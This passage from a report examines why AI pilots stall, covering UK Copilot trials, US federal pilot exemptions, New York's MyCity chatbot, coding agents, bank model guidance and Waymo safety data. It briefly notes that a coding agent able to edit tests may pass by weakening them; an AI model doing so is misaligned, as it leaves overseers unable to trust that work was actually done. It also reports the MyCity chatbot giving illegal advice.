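The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot show how much the choice of measure matters. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, the Government Digital Service tested it with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. In June 2025 it reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which ministers described as nearly two weeks a year.

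The 26 minutes came from a survey in which users estimated their own savings, with no measured baseline. People can misjudge such savings badly, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. Even an accurate estimate would not show what the civil servants did with the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product over roughly the same three months, using 1,000 licences. It too asked users for their estimates, and most were satisfied with the tool. But its evaluators also watched a small number of people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They made slides faster but less accurately, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

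The two evaluations are consistent with each other. Users in both liked the tool and thought it saved time, but only the department looked for an effect on the work itself. Too few people took part in its observed tasks to establish whether there was one, and both trials tested the Copilot of late 2024, which was much weaker than current assistants. An official deciding whether to buy licences today could learn more from the department's method than from either set of results.

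Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found in March 2025 that the government had no systematic way to gather what departments learned from their AI pilots, and few examples of successful adoption at scale. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had published a survey of 87 public bodies in which 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it. If departments do not share their results, they may repeat the mistakes of earlier pilots. The Brazilian experiment suggests that telling the right people about existing results can be worthwhile.

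### The American exemption for pilots

US federal rules distinguish pilots from deployed systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

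An agency that uses high-impact AI has to:

- test the system before deploying it, in a way that reflects real conditions
- complete an impact assessment, which covers expected benefits, data quality, costs and possible harm
- monitor the system for problems once it is in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
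- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment is the most demanding safeguard. The agency must compare the expected benefits with its existing way of working, have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment, and have a named official sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven safeguards, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

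Pilots are exempt on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in or out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. Finally, the agency must still apply the seven safeguards "where practicable". Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, describes the exemption as new, since the Biden administration's memorandum did not include it, and points out that it leaves a lot to the judgement of chief AI officers, some of whom also have unrelated duties.

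There is a good argument for such an exemption. An agency cannot write a realistic impact assessment for a system it has never used, and designing an appeals process for one it may cancel within weeks would be wasteful. But the exemption also covers work that a pilot should include. An agency would find out whether to deploy a system by testing it realistically and comparing it with the existing process, but during a pilot it is required to do this only where practicable.

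As written, the rule makes it less work to keep a system in pilot than to deploy it fully. Suppose an agency tries out an AI system that recommends which disability claims to refuse. It can run the system in two offices with a certificate from its chief AI officer and whichever safeguards it considers practicable. To use the system in every office, it must complete all seven safeguards. Each extra year in pilot postpones that work, but also most of the benefit.

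OMB does not define "limited" duration, so the exemption has no fixed end. The memorandum is stricter about waivers, which let an agency skip a safeguard for a deployed system if the safeguard would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Unlike a pilot exemption, a waiver needs annual recertification by the chief AI officer, who also has to report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it and publish a summary.

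The reporting rules have the same bias. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list their pilots in an annual inventory, but to answer the questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact systems. Moving a high-impact system out of pilot therefore gives an agency more to do and disclose.

The exemption can explain only a small part of the federal government's undeployed AI. Of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 were high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of those. Agencies never have to apply the seven safeguards to the other 88%, so the exemption gives them no reason to delay deployment.

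The safeguards may not have done much to deter agencies from deploying even high-impact systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risk. Some of these agencies may have had the safeguards and not reported them. But if an agency could deploy a system with the paperwork unfinished, it had less reason to keep the system in pilot.

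The April 2026 deadline should have given non-compliance more serious consequences. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies met the deadline, while a handful of departments were still working on their requirements afterwards. Agencies could also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, and some of the changes removed the high-impact label.

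The inventory also lists 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but that agencies decided were not, often because the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that definition "extremely narrow". An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards gains more from relabelling a system than from keeping it in pilot, because it can use the relabelled system everywhere. Many of the 110 decisions may still be correct.

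### Counting federal AI by stage

The inventory should be useful for finding stalled pilots, because agencies must report whether each use is in pre-deployment (still being developed or bought), in pilot, deployed or retired, but it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

None of the main published analyses counts uses at all four stages, but together they allow a rough estimate. Among uses whose stage is known, Brookings puts nearly 60% in pre-deployment or pilot. FedScoop reports that about 9% were retired, which leaves about 31% deployed. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses, half of the total, as deployed or piloted. Subtracting the deployed share leaves about 19% as pilots.

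| Stage | Approximate share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 41% | 1,500 |
| Pilot | 19% | 700 |
| Deployed | 31% | 1,100 |
| Retired | 9% | 300 |

The count of pilots could be off by a hundred or more, because the three analyses may treat uses with no recorded stage differently. Still, among the federal AI uses that agencies have not deployed, about twice as many seem to be in development or procurement as in pilots.

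The 700 pilots are also not necessarily stuck. The inventory is a snapshot, and many of the pilots are probably recent, since agencies reported many new uses that year. The total number of uses rose by about 70% from 2024. Global Government Forum and GovExec put the rise at 105% because they use a lower count for 2024. Part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development projects.

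A system may also stay undeployed for good reason. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI remains in research because safety standards for human spaceflight are extremely strict.

OMB collects each pilot's start date, so the inventory could show how many pilots are more than two years old. But it has no field for a planned end date or an exit rule, so it can't show which pilots are overdue. Pilots are also hard to follow from year to year because some agencies do not keep the identification numbers that would link the entries. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, and the same method could show how many were in pilot in both years.

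The data have been unreliable for years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15.

In the inventory, contractors were involved in 72% of deployed uses. Among uses not yet deployed for which agencies gave details, in-house and contracted development are about equally common. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build and test a prototype themselves but need a vendor to put it into operation. Alternatively, agencies may have started to build more in-house only recently, so those projects have had less time to reach deployment.

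Agencies have deployed general-purpose chatbots more easily. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said more than three-quarters of the large agencies had made at least one available to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Challapally and colleagues found the same pattern in companies.

Brookings also interviewed current and former federal technologists, who said that a shortage of technical staff, slow procurement and a culture that avoids risk hold projects back. Several who had scaled a pilot successfully credited a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment, much as the city officials had ranked priority from decision-makers first. Federal agencies also face a budgeting problem that the cities did not have with their letters. The budget process begins a year and a half before the financial year starts, so an agency has to request money for an AI system long before it can know what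 the system will be able to do. By the time the money arrives, the model the agency piloted may be obsolete.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City began a pilot open to the public, a chatbot on its MyCity website that answered business owners' questions about local rules. The city labelled it a test version. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that the chatbot was telling landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers and telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal.

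This was strong evidence against the chatbot, and anyone could check it by typing in the same questions. The mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online, arguing that a new technology has to be used in the real world to fix its problems. The city added clearer warnings. This response would have been reasonable if the city had also set an accuracy target and a deadline for meeting it, since the chatbot could have improved as better models came out.

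The chatbot stayed up for the rest of Adams's term. In January 2026, more than two years after the launch and 22 months after the evidence against it became public, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut it down. He called it unusable and counted its cost among the savings needed to close a budget gap.

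## Why do some industrial uses of AI leave the pilot stage and others not?

Companies can decide on an AI pilot more easily when its results are easy to check, but that is not enough. It was not enough in New York either, where the city kept its MyCity chatbot online even though anyone could check its answers. Programmers took up AI agents early, partly because software companies already had easy ways to find and undo mistakes. A lighter, stronger car part designed with AI was never made because the supply chain was set up for a different kind of part.

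Whether an industrial use of AI leaves the pilot stage depends in large part on how much effort it takes to check the output, whether an error can be undone, who bears the consequences, and how much of the surrounding work has to change.

| | Coding agents | AI-designed car parts | Bank credit models | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Cheap: automatic tests, then a reviewer | Moderate: simulation and physical tests | Cheap on old loans, slow on new ones | Slow: serious crashes are rare |
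| Undoing an error | Usually easy | Hard once the part is in cars | Partly possible | Impossible after a serious injury |
| Who bears it | The company, then its users | The manufacturer and the car's occupants | The bank and refused applicants | Passengers and other road users |
| Surrounding work | Changes little | New machines and suppliers | Changes little | Same roads, but new permits and support staff |

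These uses are a handful of contrasting cases rather than a sample, so the table can suggest explanations but not prove them.

### Coding agents and the value of a cheap test

A coding agent reads a program's files, changes them and runs the result. Suppose the insurer's programmers ask one to correct a discount in the software that calculates premiums. The agent edits a separate copy of the code. A compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, rejects the change if it is malformed. Automatic tests then run the new version on cases with known answers, such as a 45-year-old driver whose premium should be £412. If a test fails, the agent can identify which one and try again. A colleague reads the changed lines only after these checks, with the old lines displayed beside them. If a fault appears after release, the programmers can usually restore the previous version within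 minutes, though they would still have to refund any overcharged customers.

Companies developed these checks because human programmers also make mistakes. When they introduced the agent, they therefore already had a standard of evidence for every change and people who knew how to apply it.

Automatic tests also allow the agent to be less reliable. Suppose it gets a change right half the time, each attempt is independent, and the tests catch every wrong change. The chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Without the tests, a person would have to examine each attempt. Li and colleagues tested a small model that succeeded at least once on most business tasks but every time on only about a tenth. With a perfect automatic check, a user could eventually get most of those tasks done even with that model.

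Software tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and a coding agent that can edit the tests may pass by weakening them. Reviewers also have more to read when agents write more code, so some of the time saved goes into review.

### How companies restrict the agents they use

The most detailed evidence on agents of all kinds comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or in pilot. Among the 69 whose makers named a field, 48% were used in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, with some counted in more than one field. Agents had therefore spread well beyond programming by late 2025. But these are shares of a sample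 that the researchers recruited partly through AI events and their own professional networks, so they are not adoption rates.

Most of the agents worked under tight control. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had the agent follow a predefined workflow. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures and writes a report for an engineer, but cannot change the live system. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees. Several teams had started there because mistakes do less damage inside the company and an expert is close by.

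The teams had done much less to measure how well their agents worked. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with a baseline such as existing software or human work, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. The most common way to evaluate an agent was to have people check its output. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 74% who did this represent about 23 systems. Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to an expert, and spot-checked a random sample of the rest.

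Many of these organisations seem to have made up for missing evidence with human control. If an engineer approves every action that matters, the company needs less proof in advance that the agent is reliable. But this review has to continue for as long as the agent is used, and a company that accepts the work for a tool with fifty users may come to regret it if the tool has fifty thousand.

Pan and colleagues describe coding as a rare case in which compiling the code and running tests can verify the result. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and it was one of the two whose work could be verified in this way. The team kept that agent in an isolated environment and checked its output automatically. By contrast, the team with the health-insurance agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. One team is not much evidence,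 but its choice fits the idea that organisations can give an agent more freedom when its work is easy to check.

The study can't show that restrictions get agents out of the pilot stage. It had no comparison group of stalled or cancelled projects, and six of the 20 interviewed teams were still running pilots, which Pan and colleagues count as deployed. The step limits may also have loosened as models improved. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, including reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. This is some evidence that projects stall because the technology is weak, although engineers are the people most likely to see a technical problem.

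### The seat bracket that General Motors did not make

In generative design, an engineer specifies where a part attaches, what loads it must carry and what it can be made of, and software proposes shapes that meet those conditions. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (McClure and Gerdau, 2026) reports that General Motors used this method to design a seat bracket 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original. The bracket never entered production because the company's supply chain, built for stamped steel, could not accommodate its shape.

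They cite no source for this account, so the reason they give is uncertain, but it is plausible. Stamping presses a flat sheet of steel between two shaped tools, which is fast and cheap but cannot produce the branching, hollowed-out forms that generative design often favours. Toyota met a similar obstacle with a seat frame. Autodesk's *Toyota brings a generative design seat frame to the next level* reports that the frame requires 3D printing, which raises the cost, while established methods make current frames efficiently. Autodesk sells design software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

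McClure and Gerdau's conclusion that the technology worked and the organisation was not ready is too generous to the technology. A part that the factory cannot make at an acceptable price has failed one of the requirements for a car part, even if it passes every strength test. If the original bracket weighed a kilogram, the new one would take 400 grams off a car that weighs well over a tonne. New machines and suppliers would be hard to justify for that saving, and a manager who declined may simply have compared the expense with the benefit. It might be better to have the software consider only shapes that a press can stamp, and accept a smaller saving in weight.

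The bracket was also closer to a proof of concept than a pilot. It settled whether software could design a lighter part, but not whether the company could produce hundreds of thousands of them. Someone could have raised the production question on the first day with little effort.

In a 2025 McKinsey survey that McClure and Gerdau cite, 56% of respondents reported that AI had lowered costs in manufacturing, the same share as in software engineering. These are executives' reports rather than measurements, but they suggest that the bracket's problem was specific to that use rather than common to AI in manufacturing. The bracket required a different production line, which a system that predicts machine breakdowns does not.

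### The pilot trap in industrial headsets

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality, which replaces what the wearer sees, and augmented reality, which adds information to it. Companies use it to train workers, check designs and guide repairs. XR is not itself a form of AI, so if its pilots stall in the same way, at least some of the causes are probably not specific to AI.

For *Exploring Organizational Readiness and Ecosystem Coordination for Industrial XR*, Akbaba, Bozkir and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at companies that make industrial XR technology, adapt it for customers or use it. They describe a "Pilot Trap", another name for pilot purgatory, in which technically successful projects stay in innovation labs.

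Of the 17 interviewees, 15 mentioned organisational barriers such as internal politics and resistance to change, 12 mentioned money, and 7 mentioned the technology. Akbaba and colleagues call this a "Great Inversion", meaning that organisational readiness has replaced immature technology as the main obstacle. The counts only weakly support this claim, because a barrier that many people mention is not necessarily the one that stops most projects, and interviews from a single six-month period cannot show that the main obstacle has changed. Some interviewees also sell XR and may prefer to blame their customers. Cost came up nearly as often as organisation, and the two are hard to separate when a manager refuses to pay for a permanent system.

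They found that training was the most established use of XR across all the groups, and the only mature one in more conservative industries such as energy. One interviewee explained that practising on a virtual machine avoids stopping the real one, which matters in a plant running around the clock, where even a small disruption could cost millions. The same fear of disruption would make a plant reluctant to use a new system in production, however well it had done in a pilot.

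### What banks must show before they use a model

Banks have had a written account of the evidence a model needs, which most organisations running AI pilots lack. They rely on statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much to set aside for losses. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such models are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with the two other federal banking regulators and expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

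According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation has two main parts:

- The bank examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for the intended use.
- It compares the model's outputs with what happened in reality.

People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the model throughout. Monitoring continues once the model is in use. The checks should be stricter for models that affect more money or more important decisions. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should tell users about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

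A bank can gather much of its evidence about a model that predicts loan defaults before deployment, which an organisation testing a chatbot usually cannot do. The bank can run the model on old loans that its developers did not use, instead of waiting years for new loans to go bad. If the model predicts that 2% of a group of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If there are 320, the model has underestimated the risk or the economy has changed.

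However, records of old loans include only applicants whom the bank accepted, so nobody knows whether those it refused would have repaid. The bank will notice if a model approves bad borrowers, because it will lose money, but the results won't include the good borrowers whom the model harms by turning them away.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems. Banks therefore have detailed federal guidance for a model that predicts defaults, but not for an assistant that drafts letters to borrowers. In July 2026, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026)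 reported that the regulators planned to request information from the industry about generative and agentic AI.

Public evidence does not settle whether a known standard speeds up deployment or slows it down. A developer who knows what the validators will ask can prepare for it from the start, and a manager who approves a validated model has some protection if it later fails. But validation takes time and scarce experts, and repeating it for every significant change would be a burden when the underlying model is replaced each year. The standard probably delays models that a bank would otherwise have rushed into use, and helps those that would otherwise have stalled because nobody knew what evidence would be enough.

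Banks could test this. Many keep an inventory of models in development and in use, as the Federal Reserve describes. If they also recorded the dates of each trial and decision, they could compare how long they take to decide on credit models and on generative systems. The comparison would be imperfect because the systems differ, but banks could improve it by measuring decision times before and after any later regulatory guidance on generative AI. Finance accounted for a large share of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, which suggests that financial firms were willing to try these systems without a standard written for them.

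### Driverless cars and 275 million miles

Driverless cars do badly on two of the four questions, because a fatal mistake cannot be undone and the person who dies may be a pedestrian who never agreed to take part. The cars have nevertheless gone from trials into commercial service. Waymo, the leading American operator, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

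California defines the steps by which companies can move autonomous vehicles from trials to commercial use. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for permission to deploy commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The authorities can later restrict a fleet's size, speed or area, and can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules leave undefined, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

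Completing the minimum mileage is very weak evidence of safety. By the human benchmark that Waymo uses for its cities, drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.38 in the 100,000 miles that a car must complete across both phases. An average human driver would have roughly a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without an injury crash. A system that does so could be excellent, about as safe as an ordinary driver, or even somewhat worse, so most of the evidence for its safety has to come from the safety case.

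A much higher minimum could require an impractical amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

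Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove self-driving cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They called for other methods of testing and for rules that could adapt as evidence came in. They also found that safety is much easier to demonstrate for injuries than for deaths, because a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

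Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. Most of those miles came from running the service rather than preparing for it. An independent study counted about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, so roughly four-fifths of the total came later. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

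Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas. The percentages below are Waymo's, and the approximate counts follow from its published differences:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

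The first two rows contain enough crashes to be convincing evidence of the effect's direction and rough size. The 95% reduction in serious crashes rests on only three crashes. A long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could produce three by chance, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which is still a large improvement, or as high as 99%. Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and lists cases as "unknown" until their reports are available. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

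Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's table lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none there. Human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and they would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare its fatalities with those of human drivers, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths and a system whose risk stays the same, but Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and hardware.

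The human benchmark could also make the cars look safer than they are. It covers all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old vehicles, and does not adjust for time of day. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags would go off even in an empty car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

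An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the cars did slightly worse than people. The study is based on 64 driverless crashes. It also uses Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so it checks the analysis more than the underlying data.

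None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles travelled, and only Waymo published its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. California's new rules require mileage data, which should make the calculation possible for companies operating there.

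## Why would an organisation neither deploy a pilot nor cancel it?

Prolonging a trial makes sense when the extra time could change the decision. Waymo ran its cars for about a decade before it opened a driverless service to the public, and it kept learning about their safety as they drove more miles. Other pilots continue even though no further results could settle whether to deploy, probably because the people in charge would lose more by deploying or cancelling than by leaving things as they are. Economists have measured how uncertainty delays investment, but explanations for why these pilots continue rest mostly on argument and interviews.

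### What a year of waiting is worth

A company can have good reason to delay an investment even when the expected benefits exceed the cost. It usually cannot get its money back, and it will know more later, two facts that Dixit and Pindyck (1994) put at the centre of their book on investment. The option value of waiting is what a company gains by delaying a decision that is costly to reverse until it knows more. In simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982), it was sometimes best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost, even under fairly ordinary assumptions. A company that holds off on a £10 million project with expected benefits of £15 million may therefore be acting sensibly.

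Suppose a retailer has an AI system that decides how much stock each shop should order. Using it in every shop would gain the retailer £10 million if it works and lose £8 million if it does not, mostly through unsold goods and the expense of returning to the old method. The retailer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected gain from deploying now is ½ × £10 million − ½ × £8 million = £1 million.

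The retailer could instead run a pilot in a few shops for a year, at a cost of £0.5 million, and then decide. It prefers money now to money later, so it values each pound of next year's money at 90p today.

| Choice | Calculation | Value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 | 1.0 |
| Cancel now | | 0 |
| Pilot that reveals the outcome, then deploy only if the system works | −0.5 + 0.9 × (½ × 10) | 4.0 |
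| Pilot that reveals nothing, then deploy | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 | 0.4 |
| Pilot every year and never decide | −0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | −5.0 |

Waiting is the best choice if the pilot reveals the outcome, but worse than deploying if it reveals nothing. Waiting for ever is worse than cancelling. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke stated the general rule that a company should invest only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information it would bring. For the retailer, a year's delay costs £0.6 million: £0.5 million for the pilot and £0.1 million because the expected gain arrives a year late. Perfect information is worth £3.6 million, because it raises next year's expected gain from £1 million to £5 million, and the £4 million difference is discounted by a factor of 0.9 for the year's delay.

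Real pilots can give the wrong result. If the retailer's pilot is right only 55% of the time, the retailer should deploy even after an unfavourable result, because the expected gain is still slightly positive. The pilot cannot change the decision, so it provides no useful information. It has to be right about 63% of the time before running it is better than deploying at once.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes a similar test for AI, in which an organisation should not run a pilot that costs more than its information is worth unless it states another reason. Srivastava also shows how a pilot can fail to establish whether full use would be acceptable. In a made-up example, 1% of the cases an AI payment system handles are unsafe, and each one that gets through costs $200. The pilot covers 300 cases a day, and staff can review 600, so they check every case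 and catch 85% of the unsafe ones. In full use the system would handle 1,644 cases a day, and the same staff would catch only 31%. The expected loss would be about $828,000 a year, but the organisation is willing to accept only $300,000. A short calculation reveals this problem, whereas another year at 300 cases a day would not.

The value of waiting also depends on how easily a company can undo its decision. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that being able to reverse an investment later makes a company more willing to invest now. If the retailer could spot a failing system early and switch it off after losing £2 million instead of £8 million, deploying now would be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 2, or £4 million, the same as the perfect pilot. Being easy to switch off may be one reason software companies took up coding agents so readily.

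### The manager's share of the blame

These sums use the retailer's gains and losses, but a manager makes the decision. Suppose the manager receives 10% of any gain, through bonuses and promotion, and bears 30% of any loss, through blame and a damaged career. Deploying now is then worth ½ × £1 million − ½ × £2.4 million, or −£0.7 million, to the manager, although it is worth £1 million to the retailer. The company pays for another year of the pilot, so the manager loses very little by continuing it.

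The retailer should deploy if the chance of success is above 44%, but the manager will want it above 71%. If the pilot's results imply a 60% chance, the manager has a personal reason to ask for more data.

The same manager would welcome a pilot that gave a clear answer. Deploying next year only if the system works would be worth 0.9 × ½ × 1 to the manager, or £0.45 million. Uneven blame therefore makes managers reluctant to act on moderately good evidence, but it gives them no reason to avoid better evidence. It also doesn't explain why they don't cancel, since cancelling would cost the manager nothing in this example.

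The 10% and 30% figures are illustrations, not measurements. US federal technologists credited supportive supervisors, which fits the idea, because such backing reduces a manager's share of the blame. But a manager may also do nothing without being afraid, as seems to have happened in the US cities that dropped successful letters.

### Why cancelling is hard

Economists use the term "real option" for an investment that gives a company the right to make a later one, by analogy with options to buy shares. A share option has an expiry date, and its holder can see the market price but cannot change it. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) points out that many company projects have neither feature. Nobody sets a date when the right to continue expires, and the team is working to improve the project it is supposed to judge.

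This leads to what they call the "impossibility of proving failure". Even if a pilot shows that the stock system did badly in twelve shops with last year's model, the system might do better in larger shops, with cleaner data or with the next model, so somebody can always make a reasonable case for an extension.

The people most likely to make that case are those running the project. An executive with thirty projects can easily lose one, but its manager may suffer for it. If cancelling would hurt the stock system manager's reputation even slightly, and continuing would do the manager almost no harm, the manager does best to continue. Managers at one technology company told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving. Their paper is an argument supported by such conversations, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

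Money already spent can also make an extension look attractive. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes a "rational escalation" in which sunk costs play a part. Suppose that most of the retailer's £0.5 million was spent connecting the system to its tills, and a second year would cost only £0.1 million. The second year's verdict would then need to be right only 58% of the time, instead of 63%, for the extension to be worthwhile. This reasoning is sound each time, but a company can follow it for years and spend more in total than it would have approved at the start.

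Even rules meant to control pilots can favour extending them. Under Srivastava's framework, an organisation scales a system if the evidence on both risk and value is good enough, redesigns or stops it if the evidence is bad, and extends the pilot if the evidence is unclear. An extension is reasonable when it will collect the missing evidence. In the payment example, it would do so only if the organisation also changed the number of cases or the way staff review them.

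### Boards, investors and split budgets

A pilot may also be useful to a company's leaders whatever its results. *From pilot mania to portfolio discipline* (Ferrazzi, Smith and Roberts, 2026) argues that frightened executives launched large numbers of pilots because they wanted neither to look slow to their boards nor to make a big bet. It mentions a healthcare company that announced more than 900. A pilot calms the board, it says, "at least temporarily". On this view, cancelling a pilot removes something the company can show to investors, while deploying it invites questions about results.

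This is plausible, but Ferrazzi and colleagues offer no data on it, and Ferrazzi's firm coaches companies on escaping the problem. They also repeat the claim that fewer than 5% of pilots deliver value. Signalling would better explain why companies start many pilots than why they keep a particular one, because a new announcement impresses a board more than the third year of an old trial. If signalling matters a lot, listed companies should keep more undecided pilots than similar owner-run companies, whose owners can see for themselves what the pilots have achieved.

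Split budgets can prevent a good system from being deployed even when nobody is worried about blame or appearances. Suppose the retailer's innovation team pays for the pilot. In production, the IT department would pay £2 million a year for licences and support, while the savings would appear in the shops' accounts. The retailer as a whole would gain, but the head of IT would see only a new cost. The innovation team can't fund a permanent system, but it can afford another year of testing.

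The NHS AI Lab interviews and US federal budget rules both suggest that money for a trial often comes without money for what follows. A pilot whose funding ends will usually lapse. It stays in purgatory only if somebody keeps finding small sums for it or, as one NHS supplier did, offers the tool for free. Companies could check how much this funding gap matters by comparing pilots that the future user paid for with those that a central team funded.

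### Letting others go first

Evidence about an AI system can help organisations that did not pay for it. Suppose ten similar retailers are considering the same stock system, and one retailer's result would apply to all of them. A retailer that runs the perfect pilot gets £4.0 million, while one that waits for the result gets 0.9 × 5, or £4.5 million. Each would therefore prefer another to run the pilot. If they all wait, nobody learns anything, and each can expect only £0.9 million, less than the £1 million from deploying at once.

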